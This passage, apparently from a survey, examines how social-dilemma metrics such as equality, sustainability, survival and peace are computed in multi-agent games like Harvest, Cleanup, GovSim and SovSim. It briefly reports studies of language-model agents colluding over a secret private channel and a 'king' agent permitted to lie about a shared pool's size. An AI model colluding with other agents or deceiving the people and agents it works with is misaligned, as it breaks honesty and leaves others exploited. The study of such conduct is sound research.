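When every episode has the same total return, averaging each agent's returns before computing E can only raise E or leave it unchanged, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. When the totals differ, averaging the returns first can also lower E. For example, if two agents get 90 and 10 in one episode and 1 each in the next, the episodes score 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.8. The agents' combined returns of 91 and 11 score only 0.61, because nearly all of the return comes from the first episode, whereas averaging the scores weights both episodes equally.

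Researchers should compute E for each trained group and then average E over seeds, rather than average the returns first. Each seed trains a new group, so the first agent in one seed doesn't correspond to the first agent in another. Suppose the first agent cleans for the second in half the seeds, and the second cleans for the first in the other half. Averaging returns by position would give a perfect equality score, even though every group contains one agent that consistently gets no reward.

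Recent papers mostly add up rewards within a run, then average over runs. Borah sums each agent's payoff over up to 12 rounds and averages the resulting scores over five runs. Abián and colleagues apply their index to agents' accumulated payoffs at a given turn, then average over 20 seeds. Gallego computes equality from the returns of a 1,000-step episode.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) summed each language-model agent's score over 20 games of Cleanup. Equality computed from these totals was 0.937 in ordinary play and 0.670 when two of the four agents shared a private channel. They also computed the Gini coefficient for each game and averaged the results, leaving out games with totals near zero, and this ranked the conditions in the same order.

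When researchers add up returns over a longer period, the equality score can hide longer waits for a reward. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in a game where two to ten agents repeatedly compete for a jar of honey and do best as a group by taking turns. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a reduced share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

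Papadopoulos and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the average return by the highest return, rather than by using the Gini coefficient. Their score equals 1 when everyone has earned the same. To measure turn-taking, they checked how closely each agent's waiting times and number of solo wins matched a perfect rotation. With five agents, learners scored 0.96 on fairness but only 0.09 on turn-taking, compared with 0.46 for agents acting at random. In all the groups of three or more, learners scored above 0.92 on fairness but took turns less well than random agents did. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the fairness score did not reveal this poor turn-taking. They used a simple learning method and note that a stronger one might do better.

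A correct count of wins can still miss their order. If agents A and B win in the order ABABABAB, each wins four times and never waits more than one episode between wins. In the order ABBAABBA, each also wins four times, but the waits vary from none to two episodes. Any measure based on total returns gives both sequences a perfect score. Only the part of the turn-taking measure based on waiting times distinguishes them, giving both agents 1 in the first sequence and about 0.75 and 0.8 in the second.

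One remedy is to slide a short window along the run and score each window separately. With N agents taking turns, the window must be at least N episodes long for everyone to have a turn. The two agents that swap places every episode score 1 in every two-episode window. If they swapped only every 100 episodes, they would score 0.5 in nearly every window, although their returns over 200 episodes would still be equal.

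### What the coefficient leaves out

The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on which agent has which return. Perolat and colleagues found that inequality rises on maps with walls, where agents can keep others away from the apples, but researchers can't tell from a lower E which agents were kept out. They also can't tell whether the same agent came last every time unless they compare scores over short and long periods.

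Groups with very different distributions of returns can have the same E. Suppose the agents in Group B have returns of 57, 9, 7 and 7. The returns add up to 80 and the gaps between pairs add up to 152, as in Group A, so the two groups have the same total return and equality. But in Group A two agents took nearly everything and one got nothing, while in Group B one agent was far ahead and everybody ate at least seven apples. Someone worried about starvation would prefer Group B, and someone worried about one agent dominating the rest would prefer Group A.

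How much a transfer changes the coefficient also depends on the agents' ranks rather than their need. If Group A's second agent gave one of its 36 apples to the third, which has 4, E would rise from 0.525 to 0.531. E would rise by the same amount if the third agent gave one of its 4 apples to the fourth, which has none, because in both cases the apple moves down one place in the ranking. An apple from the first agent to the fourth moves down three places and raises E three times as much.

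E depends only on each agent's share of the total return, so it doesn't measure the size of the gaps in apples. If every return in Group A doubled, the gap between the first agent and the fourth would grow from 40 apples to 80, but E would still be 0.525.

Finally, E is computed from rewards alone, so it doesn't reflect what agents did to earn them. If Group A's two cleaners had received 40 and 36 apples, and the two agents that hardly cleaned had received 4 and 0, E would still have been 0.525.

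## Sustainability: whether the resource lasts

Total return and equality don't depend on when agents collect their rewards. The third measure that Perolat and colleagues proposed, sustainability, depends on nothing else. For each agent i, let t_i be the average step at which it receives a positive reward. Sustainability, written S, is the mean of these averages over the agents:

S = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N) / N

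As with total return, researchers average the result over many episodes.

In the orchard example, every agent in Group C ate at steps 2, 4, …, 20, so each t_i is 11 and S is 11. Group B's agents ate steadily from start to finish, so S is about 50. Steady collection over the whole episode always gives roughly T/2. If a group harvests steadily until the resource runs out at step L, S is roughly L/2, so a score far below T/2 suggests an early collapse.

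An S of 250 therefore means steady collection in a 500-step episode but suggests exhaustion halfway through a 1,000-step one. Dividing S by T makes episodes of different lengths comparable and gives 0.11 for Group C and 0.5 for Group B. This doesn't help if the episode ends when the resource runs out. If the game had stopped at step 20, Group C would have scored 11 out of 20, slightly above the midpoint, so stripping the orchard would have looked like steady use.

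The formula uses only the sign of a reward, not its size. That makes no difference in Harvest, where every apple is worth 1, but it matters when agents choose how much to take. Someone who catches 30 tons of fish in January and 1 ton in each later month has the same average time, 6.5 months, as someone who catches 10 tons every month. Penalties cause a smaller problem. If an agent picks an apple in the same step as a hit that subtracts 50 from its reward, its total for that step is −49, so the apple doesn't count.

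Descriptions of S can also be misleading. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* calls it "the average number of time steps at which apples are collected". Taken literally, that is a count of steps, which would be about 17.5 for Group B and 10 for Group C. This count would mostly repeat the information in total return. The paper cites the 2017 definitions, so it probably uses the usual formula.

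### Agents that never eat

Group A has no S at all under the formula as written. Its first two agents ate steadily, so their average time is 50.5. The third ate only at steps 1 to 4, for an average of 2.5. The fourth never ate, so it has no average time. The group's score depends on what the researcher does about that:

| Treatment | S for Group A |
|---|---|
| Leave the fourth agent out | 34.5 |
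| Count its time as 0 | 25.9 |
| Count its time as 100, the last step | 50.9 |
| Average over apples instead of agents | 48.1 |

The first two options make it look as if Group A's orchard ran out between steps 50 and 70, although it fed two agents for all 100 steps. The third option places Group A above Group B because it scores an agent that gets no apples as if it were patient. Averaging over apples describes the orchard best, since each of the 80 apples has the same weight and the third agent's four early apples barely affect the score. Averaging over agents better shows how long each agent had access to the orchard, but a low score can mean either that the resource failed or that some agents were shut out.

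The choice may explain some odd scores in Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Agents can't exhaust the apples in Gathering, yet the first policies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for this game had an average S of only 299 in 1,000-step episodes. The lowest value was 180. If 36 per cent of the agents ate steadily, the rest never ate, and the software counted the missing times as 0, S would be 180. Equality would be about 0.36, close to the lowest value Gallego reports for these policies, 0.35. If this happened, S was measuring the exclusion of agents rather than the depletion of apples.

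### Late and sparse harvests

Agents can raise S by eating late or hardly at all, so a higher S isn't always better. If Group C had eaten its 40 apples at steps 82, 84, …, 100, its S would have been 91. If each agent had eaten only one apple, at the last step, S would have been 100, the highest possible score, but the group would have eaten only four apples in total.

Even a well-run group has a reason to score above T/2, because apples left on the trees at the reset earn no reward. To maximize total return, the group should spare the trees for most of the episode and strip them just before the end.

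Gallego's results for Gathering show how little a high S can mean:

| Policy | U | S |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.77 | 508 |
| Walk to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 490 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 1.85 | 299 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best result | 4.59 | 503 |

The Q-learner is a simple program that learns by keeping a table of how well each action has worked in each of 4,320 simplified situations. It has the highest S and the lowest U. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each can supply one apple every 25 steps, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step over a long episode. The best policies came within 5 per cent of that limit, while the Q-learner collected about a sixth of it. Both have an S near 500 because they spread their collection evenly over the episode, regardless of how much they collected.

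S is more informative in Cleanup, where the supply can fail. Agents that always walk to the nearest apple never clean, so they eat the initial apples and then find almost none. Their S is 16, compared with 433 for the best policy. But even in Cleanup, S measures when agents ate, not how many apples remained. Gallego's description of S to the language models as "long-term apple availability" therefore overstated what the formula measures.

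A plot of the group's running total against time shows the pattern that S reduces to a single number. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* includes such a plot for one episode of Harvest. With the paper's own method, the curve is almost straight, which means the agents collected at a nearly constant rate. A group that ate only at the beginning and end of an episode could have the same S, but its curve would be flat in the middle.

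### Counting what is left

A more direct approach is to look at the resource itself. Perolat and colleagues did this informally, with videos. In one video, the agents had eaten every apple by about step 500 of 1,100, a time that can't be determined from S.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues count the apples remaining on the map. This count needs no special rule for agents that never eat, and it separates a group that has destroyed its orchard from one that has merely stopped picking. The results for their open Harvest map show its weakness:

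| What agents learned to maximise | Apples left | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 0.9 | 67 |
| The group's reward | 23.7 | 420 |
| An altruistic target | 37.7 | 255 |

The altruistic target comes from social value orientation, a method that penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' average reward departs from a chosen ratio. Guo and colleagues set that ratio as far as possible in favour of the others. The resulting agents left 59 per cent more apples than agents trained on the group's reward, but earned 39 per cent less. They explain that altruistic agents may avoid apples so that others can have them, and that in extreme cases nobody eats and the count of remaining apples stays high. They consider the count reliable when agents are rewarded for collecting apples in the ordinary way.

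The largest stock doesn't give the largest harvest. Apples regrow only in empty spots, so a full orchard produces no new apples. In this version of Harvest, an empty spot refills with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples are nearby, and having more than three doesn't raise that probability. If sustainability is measured by counting the remaining apples, a group scores higher for sparing more of them long after this has stopped helping.

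One remedy is to compare the stock with what good management would leave. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language models that draw on a shared energy reserve, calculates two benchmark paths for the reserve, one for a planner acting for the whole group and one for users acting without cooperation. The planner's path also shows whether sustained use was feasible. Such a benchmark is easy to calculate for a single pool with a known growth rule, but much harder for a grid of apples, where growth depends on which apples the agents leave.

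### Survival in GovSim

Researchers who place language models in shared-resource games usually measure survival. Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

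If the lake is full, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Piatti and colleagues use this figure in several of their measures:

- *Survival time* is the last month in which the stock is above 5 tons.
- *Survival rate* is the share of runs with a survival time of 12 months.
- *Efficiency* is the total catch divided by 600 tons, which is 50 tons a month for 12 months, with a maximum of 1.
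- *Over-usage* is the share of individual catches above the sustainability threshold, the most that the group can take without leaving a smaller stock for next month. With this growth rule, the threshold is half the current stock.

The results below, for some of the models of 2024, combine all three versions of the game, with five runs of each:

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time | Catch per agent | Over-usage |
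|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 47.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 15.7% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 10.8% |

GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of 15 runs. Over-usage is a poor guide to whether a resource will last. Llama-3-8B emptied the pool in the first month of every run, but its over-usage was less than half that of Qwen-110B, which lasted more than four months on average.

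One problem is that the published formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five agents each take 20 tons, they empty a full lake, but over-usage is 0 because none of them exceeds the group limit of 50 tons. Some reported values don't fit this formula either. Llama-3-70B also emptied the pool in the first month of every run, and its reported over-usage was 38.7 per cent. But at most one of the five agents can take more than half of a pool, so the formula can give at most 20 per cent. Perhaps the software counts what agents asked for rather than what they received.

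Survival time depends on the stock at the start of each month, so a group that empties the lake in month 12, the last month of the run, still gets a perfect score. A group that never fishes also gets a perfect score, though its efficiency would be 0 and its S undefined.

Survival time can reflect damage that S barely registers, and vice versa. Suppose a group harvests an orchard steadily and destroys it at step 90 of 100. S is about 45, close to the 50 it would be if the orchard had lasted, while survival time is 90, the step of the collapse. In another orchard, the patches die one after another but a few apples remain at the end. Survival time is then 100, the same as for an undamaged orchard. If agents ate three quarters of their apples in the first half of the episode and a quarter in the second, at a steady rate within each half, S would be 38, low enough to suggest a decline. The individual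 t_i also show which agents lost access early, whereas survival time describes the whole resource and can't be broken down by agent.

Later papers use different subsets of these measures. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports only survival, as a percentage of the 12 rounds, and the group's total harvest. These are enough to identify a group that preserves the resource by not using it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five measures and also combines them into a weighted score that emphasises survival time, survival rate and low over-usage. Because survival rate is calculated from survival times, the score counts the same outcome twice.

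### Repeating GovSim with newer models

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the most powerful models could sustain the resource. They also found that groups lasted longer with a "universalization" prompt, which tells an agent what would happen to the resource if everyone took as much as it plans to take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), an early replication, found that without this prompt, large models could still cooperate but smaller ones failed.

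Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiments with recent small open models, including Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on the larger one's output. Some of these sustained the resource, most notably one with 14 billion parameters, so size no longer separates success from failure as it did in 2024. The universalization prompt helped again. Silverio and colleagues also compared it with other kinds of social reasoning and found that most of its benefit came from the numbers in the prompt rather than the moral principle. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

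A group may fail because its members are greedy or because they can't work out how much is safe to take, and survival time doesn't distinguish between these causes. A prompt that includes the safe amount can raise survival without making any agent more willing to hold back.

### Unequal power in SovSim

Borah's game with a "king", SovSim, adapts GovSim to groups with unequal power. The four agents start with a pool of $120. After each of up to 12 rounds, the remaining money doubles, up to $120, unless less than $12 is left, in which case the pool collapses. The game has four versions:

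- With equal power, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same limit.
- A king also chooses last and may take everything that remains.
- In the harshest version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king that could lie. GPT-5's groups survived every run with equal power or a boss, but none with a king. GPT-4o's groups survived every run with an ordinary king and three of the five runs with a king that could lie.

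These falls are relative to each model's own starting point, so o4-mini's drop from 40 per cent to 0 with a boss counts as much as GPT-4o-mini's drop from 100 per cent to 0. With only five runs, each run accounts for 20 percentage points of the survival rate. Survival rate and average survival time can also move in opposite directions. When o3's king gained the ability to lie, the survival rate fell from 40 to 20 per cent, but average survival time rose from 7.2 to 8.6 rounds. Both times have wide margins of error, so the rise may be due to chance.

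Survival alone doesn't show who caused a collapse. Borah therefore corrects the over-usage measure by comparing each agent's withdrawal with an equal share of the safe amount ($15 when the pool is full), and reports it separately for leaders and the rest. The leader extraction rate is the fraction the leader takes of the money left by the others, averaged over rounds. Across the eleven models, its correlation with survival time was −0.86, so groups whose leaders took a larger fraction tended to collapse sooner.

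Not knowing the safe amount doesn't explain these collapses. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable withdrawal on all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its groups with a king collapsed within one or two rounds. Three agents can't preserve the pool by limiting their own withdrawals if the fourth is allowed to take everything they leave.

With equal power, five of the six models in Borah's main comparison had a survival rate of 100 per cent, so survival does not distinguish them, but their payoffs differ. GPT-4o's groups took less than the sustainable amount, yet earned more in total than GPT-5's (1,052 compared with 925). This is because a dollar left in the pool pays each of the four agents a quarter, or one dollar in all, whereas a dollar taken out pays the group only a third of a dollar. But the efficiency measure, which Borah carried over from GovSim, counts unused capacity as waste, so GPT-4o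 scores 0.81 and GPT-5 a perfect 1.

A survival rate of 100 per cent can also include groups that emptied the pool, because the published survival times seem to count the round of the collapse. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned exactly 920 in every run with equal power. Four agents earn that amount if they take $60 in each of the first eleven rounds, for a payoff of 80 per round, and all $120 in the twelfth, for a payoff of 40. Taking $60 in the last round as well would have earned them 960. The agents knew how many rounds remained, so it is plausible that they emptied the pool in the last one. Borah's formula counts only rounds that end with at least $12 in the pool, which would make the survival time 11, but the reported value is 12. Similarly, the groups under GPT-4o-mini's king took about $117 in the first round and have a reported survival time of 1 rather than 0.

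S wouldn't show the final grab either. Each agent took something in every round, so its average time would be 6.5, the same as with steady use. The amount left after the last round would show the grab.

A resource can also last because fewer agents remain to use it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) separates this outcome from one where everyone survives, using a version of GovSim in which agents can starve. Five agents share a fishery and write their own rules, which can allow them to fine excessive catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. That advantage disappeared in the harshest setting, where the harvest couldn't feed everyone. Without reserves from earlier rounds, the agents had to reduce their needs or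 let someone starve, and measuring only the fish stock would give both choices the same score.

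## Peace: how often agents remove one another

An orchard can also last because agents keep one another out of it. Peace, written P, is the fourth measure that Perolat and colleagues proposed, and it records how much time agents lose to the time-out beam. For N agents and an episode of T steps,

P = N − (total steps that agents spend in time-outs) / T

Peace is the average number of agents in play. Groups A and C had no time-outs, so both score 4. Group B had four time-outs of 25 steps each, or 100 steps in all, so it scores 4 − 100/100 = 3.

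The formula allows P to take any value from 0 to N. A group scores N if no agent is ever removed, but it can hardly reach 0. An agent alone on the map has no one left to hit it, so P stays at 1 or above unless the last agents hit each other in the same step. Dividing P by N makes groups of different sizes comparable. For example, 3 out of 4 agents and 9 out of 12 both give 0.75.

### What the score registers

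P depends only on successful hits. Missed shots don't change it, and neither does the time an agent spends chasing and aiming, although Perolat and colleagues point out that this time is what an agent really loses by tagging. An agent that fires at every step counts as fully active. Gallego tells his language models that peace "counts agents not involved in attack beam conflicts", which is wrong because attackers are involved in those conflicts and the formula still counts them as active.

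The score doesn't register threats either. If an agent guards a patch so effectively that nobody comes near it, P stays at N.

P also doesn't depend on which agents lost the time or what they could have done with it. Group B would score 3 whether each agent sat out once or one agent sat out four times. Four time-outs would keep that agent out for the whole 100-step episode, and we can rule this out only because all four agents ate 17 or 18 apples. If Group C had started shooting after step 20, its P would have fallen, but no agent would have lost an apple, since there were none left to pick.

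The effect of one hit on P also varies with the rules:

| Game | What a hit does | Episode length | Fall in P per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, Perolat and colleagues | Removes the target for 25 steps | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Harvest, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | Stops the target acting for 25 steps | 250 | 0.1 |
| Harvest variant in OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues | Returns the target to a starting point, where it can't act for 12 steps | 400 | 0.03 |
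| Gathering, Gallego | Removes the target for 25 steps, but only on the second hit | 1,000 | 0, then 0.025 |
| Harvest and Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues | Fines the target 50 | 1,000 in Harvest | 0 |

When a beam fines agents without removing them, P stays at N regardless of the number of fines. The inequity-aversion experiments would therefore get a perfect peace score despite the agents' heavy losses to fines. In Gallego's Cleanup, a hit fines its target 50 points and removes it for 25 steps, and P counts only the removal.

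Other games fall between these cases. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), a hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and another hit within 50 steps also deducts 10 points from the target. P doesn't include this deduction, even if freezing is counted as a time-out. In the version of Cleanup used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit moves the target to a random starting location. That paper counts shots instead of time-outs, and the number of shots falls during training to between 50 and 100 per episode with every algorithm tested. Because this count includes misses, it reflects the effort agents put into shooting better than a count of time-outs would, but it is a worse measure of harm.

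When Gallego gave language models only the average reward as feedback in Gathering, they wrote policies with several levels of combat. In one, agents chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away and fled when they were one hit from removal. When the models also received the social measures, they wrote policies that gave each agent the squares it could reach first, and no agent ever fired. Gallego regards the combat as wasted effort. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same total return, 4.58 and 4.59 per step, so the waste can't have been large on average.

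The meaning of the letter P varies between papers. Several papers use it both for peace and for the payoff when two players defect. Hughes and colleagues use it for contribution to the public good in Cleanup, meaning the number of waste cells the group cleans.

### Twelve learners and a time-out beam

Perolat and colleagues introduced the measure in a study of twelve agents on a large, open Harvest map. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. No agent was rewarded for the group's success. In earlier experiments with people, players of a similar game could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a time-out because a time-out affects play and not just the scores.

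Training went through three phases. The first, called naivety, lasted until about episode 900. Agents began by taking random actions, including firing. They found no benefit in tagging and soon gave it up, so P rose. Apples remained plentiful throughout each episode.

The second phase, tragedy, lasted from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. During this phase, the overharvesting described earlier cut total return to less than half its starting level. Sustainability, which had been declining slowly since the start, dropped sharply.

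In the third phase, maturity, the agents learned that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. At first they tagged one another only when apples were very scarce, but later they also did it when apples were more abundant. P fell steadily, while total return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their levels before the collapse. A video of play after 3,900 episodes shows the apples lasting until the end.

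Every time-out removes one harvester, so the fall in P directly measures how far the pressure on the orchard eased. Fewer active agents were collecting slightly more apples than the full group had at the start, so each must have collected more per step. Without being designed to do so, the agents had solved the tragedy of the commons by shrinking the working population to a size the orchard could support.

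Perolat and colleagues then repeated the training without the tagging action. No agent could be removed, so P was always 12, but the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and final sustainability was considerably lower than with tagging. A ranking by peace would still put this group above the one with tagging.

#### Territory and walls

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest there at a rate the apples could sustain. The other eleven roamed more widely and stripped most of the remaining map, but the tagger still ate more than they did.

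This fits a familiar economic argument that an owner who can exclude everyone else has a reason to preserve the stock, because nobody else will take what the owner leaves. But such an arrangement is hard to detect from P. If the other agents learn to stay away, the owner rarely has to fire, and P can be close to 12 while one agent controls the best-kept apples.

Perolat and colleagues studied exclusion among agents with equal abilities by letting all twelve agents tag and comparing four maps. The first had walled regions with a single entrance each. The second had the same walls, but in one region the apples grew closer together and so regrew faster. The third had extra entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out.

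They also checked whether the same agent stayed ahead, by following the later returns of the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes on each map. On the two maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared where the regions were equally productive, but not where one region was richer. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

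#### How much tagging is best for the group

Perolat and colleagues also estimated what an agent gains by tagging. They mixed policies that tag with policies that don't, in varying proportions, and recorded each kind's average return. After 500 episodes of training, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mix, so each agent had a reason to tag regardless of what the others did.

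The group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. Self-interest therefore led to more tagging than was good for the group. But a group with no taggers would also have done worse than this mix, so the highest possible peace score wasn't the right target on this map.

Later work suggests that these findings depend on the game. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten ordinary deep Q-learners in a Harvest game that also had a time-out beam. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then declined to about 50 without recovering, and sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. The agents could see only five squares in each direction, whereas those of Perolat and colleagues could see twenty squares ahead. This is one of several differences that might explain why returns didn't recover despite the beam.

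In the berry-growing game of *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), agents with different tastes could cooperate by concentrating on one type of berry. They did this more fully when they couldn't zap one another with a beam. Agents zapped one another more when walls divided the map into quadrants, which made it harder to escape a beam and forced agents to compete for nearby berries.

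### High peace without cooperation

P can be low because agents tag others to drive them away from food, or because they tag agents that would otherwise ruin the orchard. The tagging in Perolat and colleagues' third phase fits neither case exactly, since each agent tagged for its own benefit and the group gained as a side effect.

A high P is just as ambiguous. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that fighting can stop because some agents have learned to give way. Six agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses "hawk" or "dove" knowing only who its opponent is. Two doves get 0 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 5, and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each.

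Rachum and colleagues measured how often each agent played hawk against each of the others. They counted one agent as dominating another if its rate exceeded the other's by more than 0.55. The 300 groups they trained settled into 248 different pecking orders, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. These orders depended on agents being able to recognise one another.

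Once a hierarchy is firmly established, the higher-ranked agent in each encounter plays hawk, the lower-ranked one plays dove, and nobody fights. In a perfect ranking, the top agent gains 5 in every encounter and the bottom agent loses 2. If each pair took turns playing hawk instead, every agent would average 1.5 per encounter. Both cases would have no fights and the same total return, so only the individual returns would distinguish them. The game has no time-outs, but the same problem arises in Harvest if a weaker agent leaves a patch whenever a stronger one arrives. Rachum and colleagues see hierarchies as useful because they prevent damaging fights.

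Agents can also avoid conflict by giving up. *Fairness over Equality* trained ten Harvest agents, half earning 0.5 per apple and half earning 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving. The high earners took all the remaining apples and had a low peace score because they were now in conflict with one another. The low earners stayed out of that conflict because they were not in the apple area, which is hardly a sign of cooperation.

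*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports a similar result. One of its baselines is MATE, a method in which agents exchange reward tokens of a fixed size. When the size of the game's rewards decayed or fluctuated during training, MATE's sustainability in Harvest deteriorated significantly. The paper's own method coped better with the changes but had a lower peace score in both cases, so choosing between the methods by peace would have favoured MATE, which was failing to preserve the apples.

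### Who hits whom

To separate predation from enforcement, researchers need to know which agents fire, which they hit and what the targets had done. This is easiest when the game marks rule-breakers, as in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020). Agents in that game eat berries worth 4 points each. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point for each further berry. In some versions of the game, eating a poisonous berry breaks a rule, and all the other agents see the offender change colour.

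Agents can hit one another with a beam that takes away points but removes nobody. Each hit takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target is a marked offender, the shooter also receives 35, for a net gain of 15. The group therefore loses 20 points when a hit lands on an offender and 55 when it lands on an innocent agent. P would be the same in either case, but counting the two kinds of hit separately shows whether agents are enforcing the rule or shooting indiscriminately.

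Köster and colleagues found that adding a pointless rule against eating a harmless type of berry helped agents learn to punish offenders and obey the rules more quickly and reliably. The extra rule gave them more chances to practise enforcement. A group that is still learning could therefore be punishing more often and doing better as a result.

#### Hits by type of agent

Most games don't mark offenders, but researchers can still break the results down by type of agent. *Fairness over Equality* reports how many agents each type hits, which describes the shooters, and each type's peace score, which describes the targets.

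This breakdown revealed a problem with social value orientation, here set to reward agents for earning as much as the others. Low and high earners hit other agents about equally often, but high earners had a lower peace score, so they must have been hit more often. The paper concludes that low earners were deliberately targeting high earners, since sending a richer agent into a time-out narrows the gap in rewards. The paper's own fairness method removed this difference in peace scores.

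The conclusion is plausible, but these two measures alone can't prove it. Suppose each type makes 10 hits, and high earners receive 15 of the 20. At least two patterns would fit (the numbers are invented):

| Shooter and target | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Low earner hits low earner | 0 | 5 |
| Low earner hits high earner | 10 | 5 |
| High earner hits low earner | 5 | 0 |
| High earner hits high earner | 5 | 10 |

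In the first pattern, low earners hit only high earners. In the second, low earners show no preference and high earners hit one another. Both patterns produce the same number of hits by each type and the same number of time-outs for each type. A count for every pair of shooter and target would distinguish them, and the software already has to identify both agents to apply the time-out.

#### Hits on agents with a bad reputation

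Wu goes a step further and asks whether the targets had behaved badly. The ten agents in this version of Harvest form opinions of one another, from −1 to 1, based on what they see:

- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view gets a negative mark. If it stands next to such an apple and spares it, the mark is positive.
- If an observer sees no apples at all, every agent in view gets a negative mark.
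- Firing at an agent in good standing earns a negative mark. Firing at one with a bad reputation has no effect on the shooter's standing.

An agent's reputation is the average of others' opinions, smoothed over time, and Wu adds it to the agent's training reward. Agents may keep their opinions to themselves, share them with others within five squares, or share them with the whole group. The new measure, punishment accuracy, is

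(hits on agents with a negative reputation) / (all hits)

Wu describes it as a share of beam uses, but the formula includes only shots that hit someone. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| | No reputation | Private opinions | Shared nearby | Shared with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per agent | About 50 | Above 110 | Above 110 | Highest |
| Sustainability | About 260 | Higher, but very variable | Higher still | Highest |
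| Peace | Lowest | Highest, about equal to shared nearby | Highest, about equal to private | Slightly lower |
| Equality | About equal to private | High | High | Lowest |
| Punishment accuracy | Lowest | Intermediate | Intermediate | Highest |

Reputation more than doubled the return and raised peace, whereas in the third phase of the 2017 experiment peace fell as the return rose. Reputation gave agents a reason to spare the last apples, so they didn't need to remove as many rivals to keep the apples from running out.

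Sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest return but the lowest equality. Wu suggests that everybody then recognises an agent with a bad reputation, so it suffers repeated time-outs and may get few chances to restore its standing. The punishment accuracy scores fit this explanation, because hits fell most consistently on agents with bad reputations when opinions reached the whole group. Wu considers sharing with nearby agents the best balance.

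Punishment accuracy also has weaknesses. If six of the ten agents have bad reputations, an agent firing at random will score about 0.6, so the score means little without the share of agents in bad standing. The training reward also penalises hits on agents in good standing, so a high score partly shows that training worked as intended. Finally, an agent can have a bad reputation without having done anything wrong. If it walks into a patch that another agent has stripped, any agent that sees it there gives it a negative mark, and a later hit on it counts as accurate.

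The measure doesn't reflect the amount of punishment either. P differs between groups that make no hits, two hits and 200 hits. On this measure, the groups that make two and 200 both score 1 if all their targets have bad reputations, and the group that makes none has no score because the formula gives 0/0.

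## Whether equal returns are fair when work and abilities differ

None of the four measures from 2017 accounts for how much work each agent does, so two agents with equal returns get a perfect equality score even if only one of them cleaned the river. To find out whether a group shared the work, researchers have to record what each agent did as well as what it earned.

### Counting work in Cleanup

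Hughes and colleagues measured contribution by adding up the waste cells that all the agents cleaned in an episode. In the orchard example, Group A contributed 60, Group B 58 and Group C nothing. The sum identifies groups that neglect the river, but it doesn't show who did the work. In the groups that solved the dilemma in their Cleanup experiment, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The sum would have been the same if all five had taken turns doing that cleaning.

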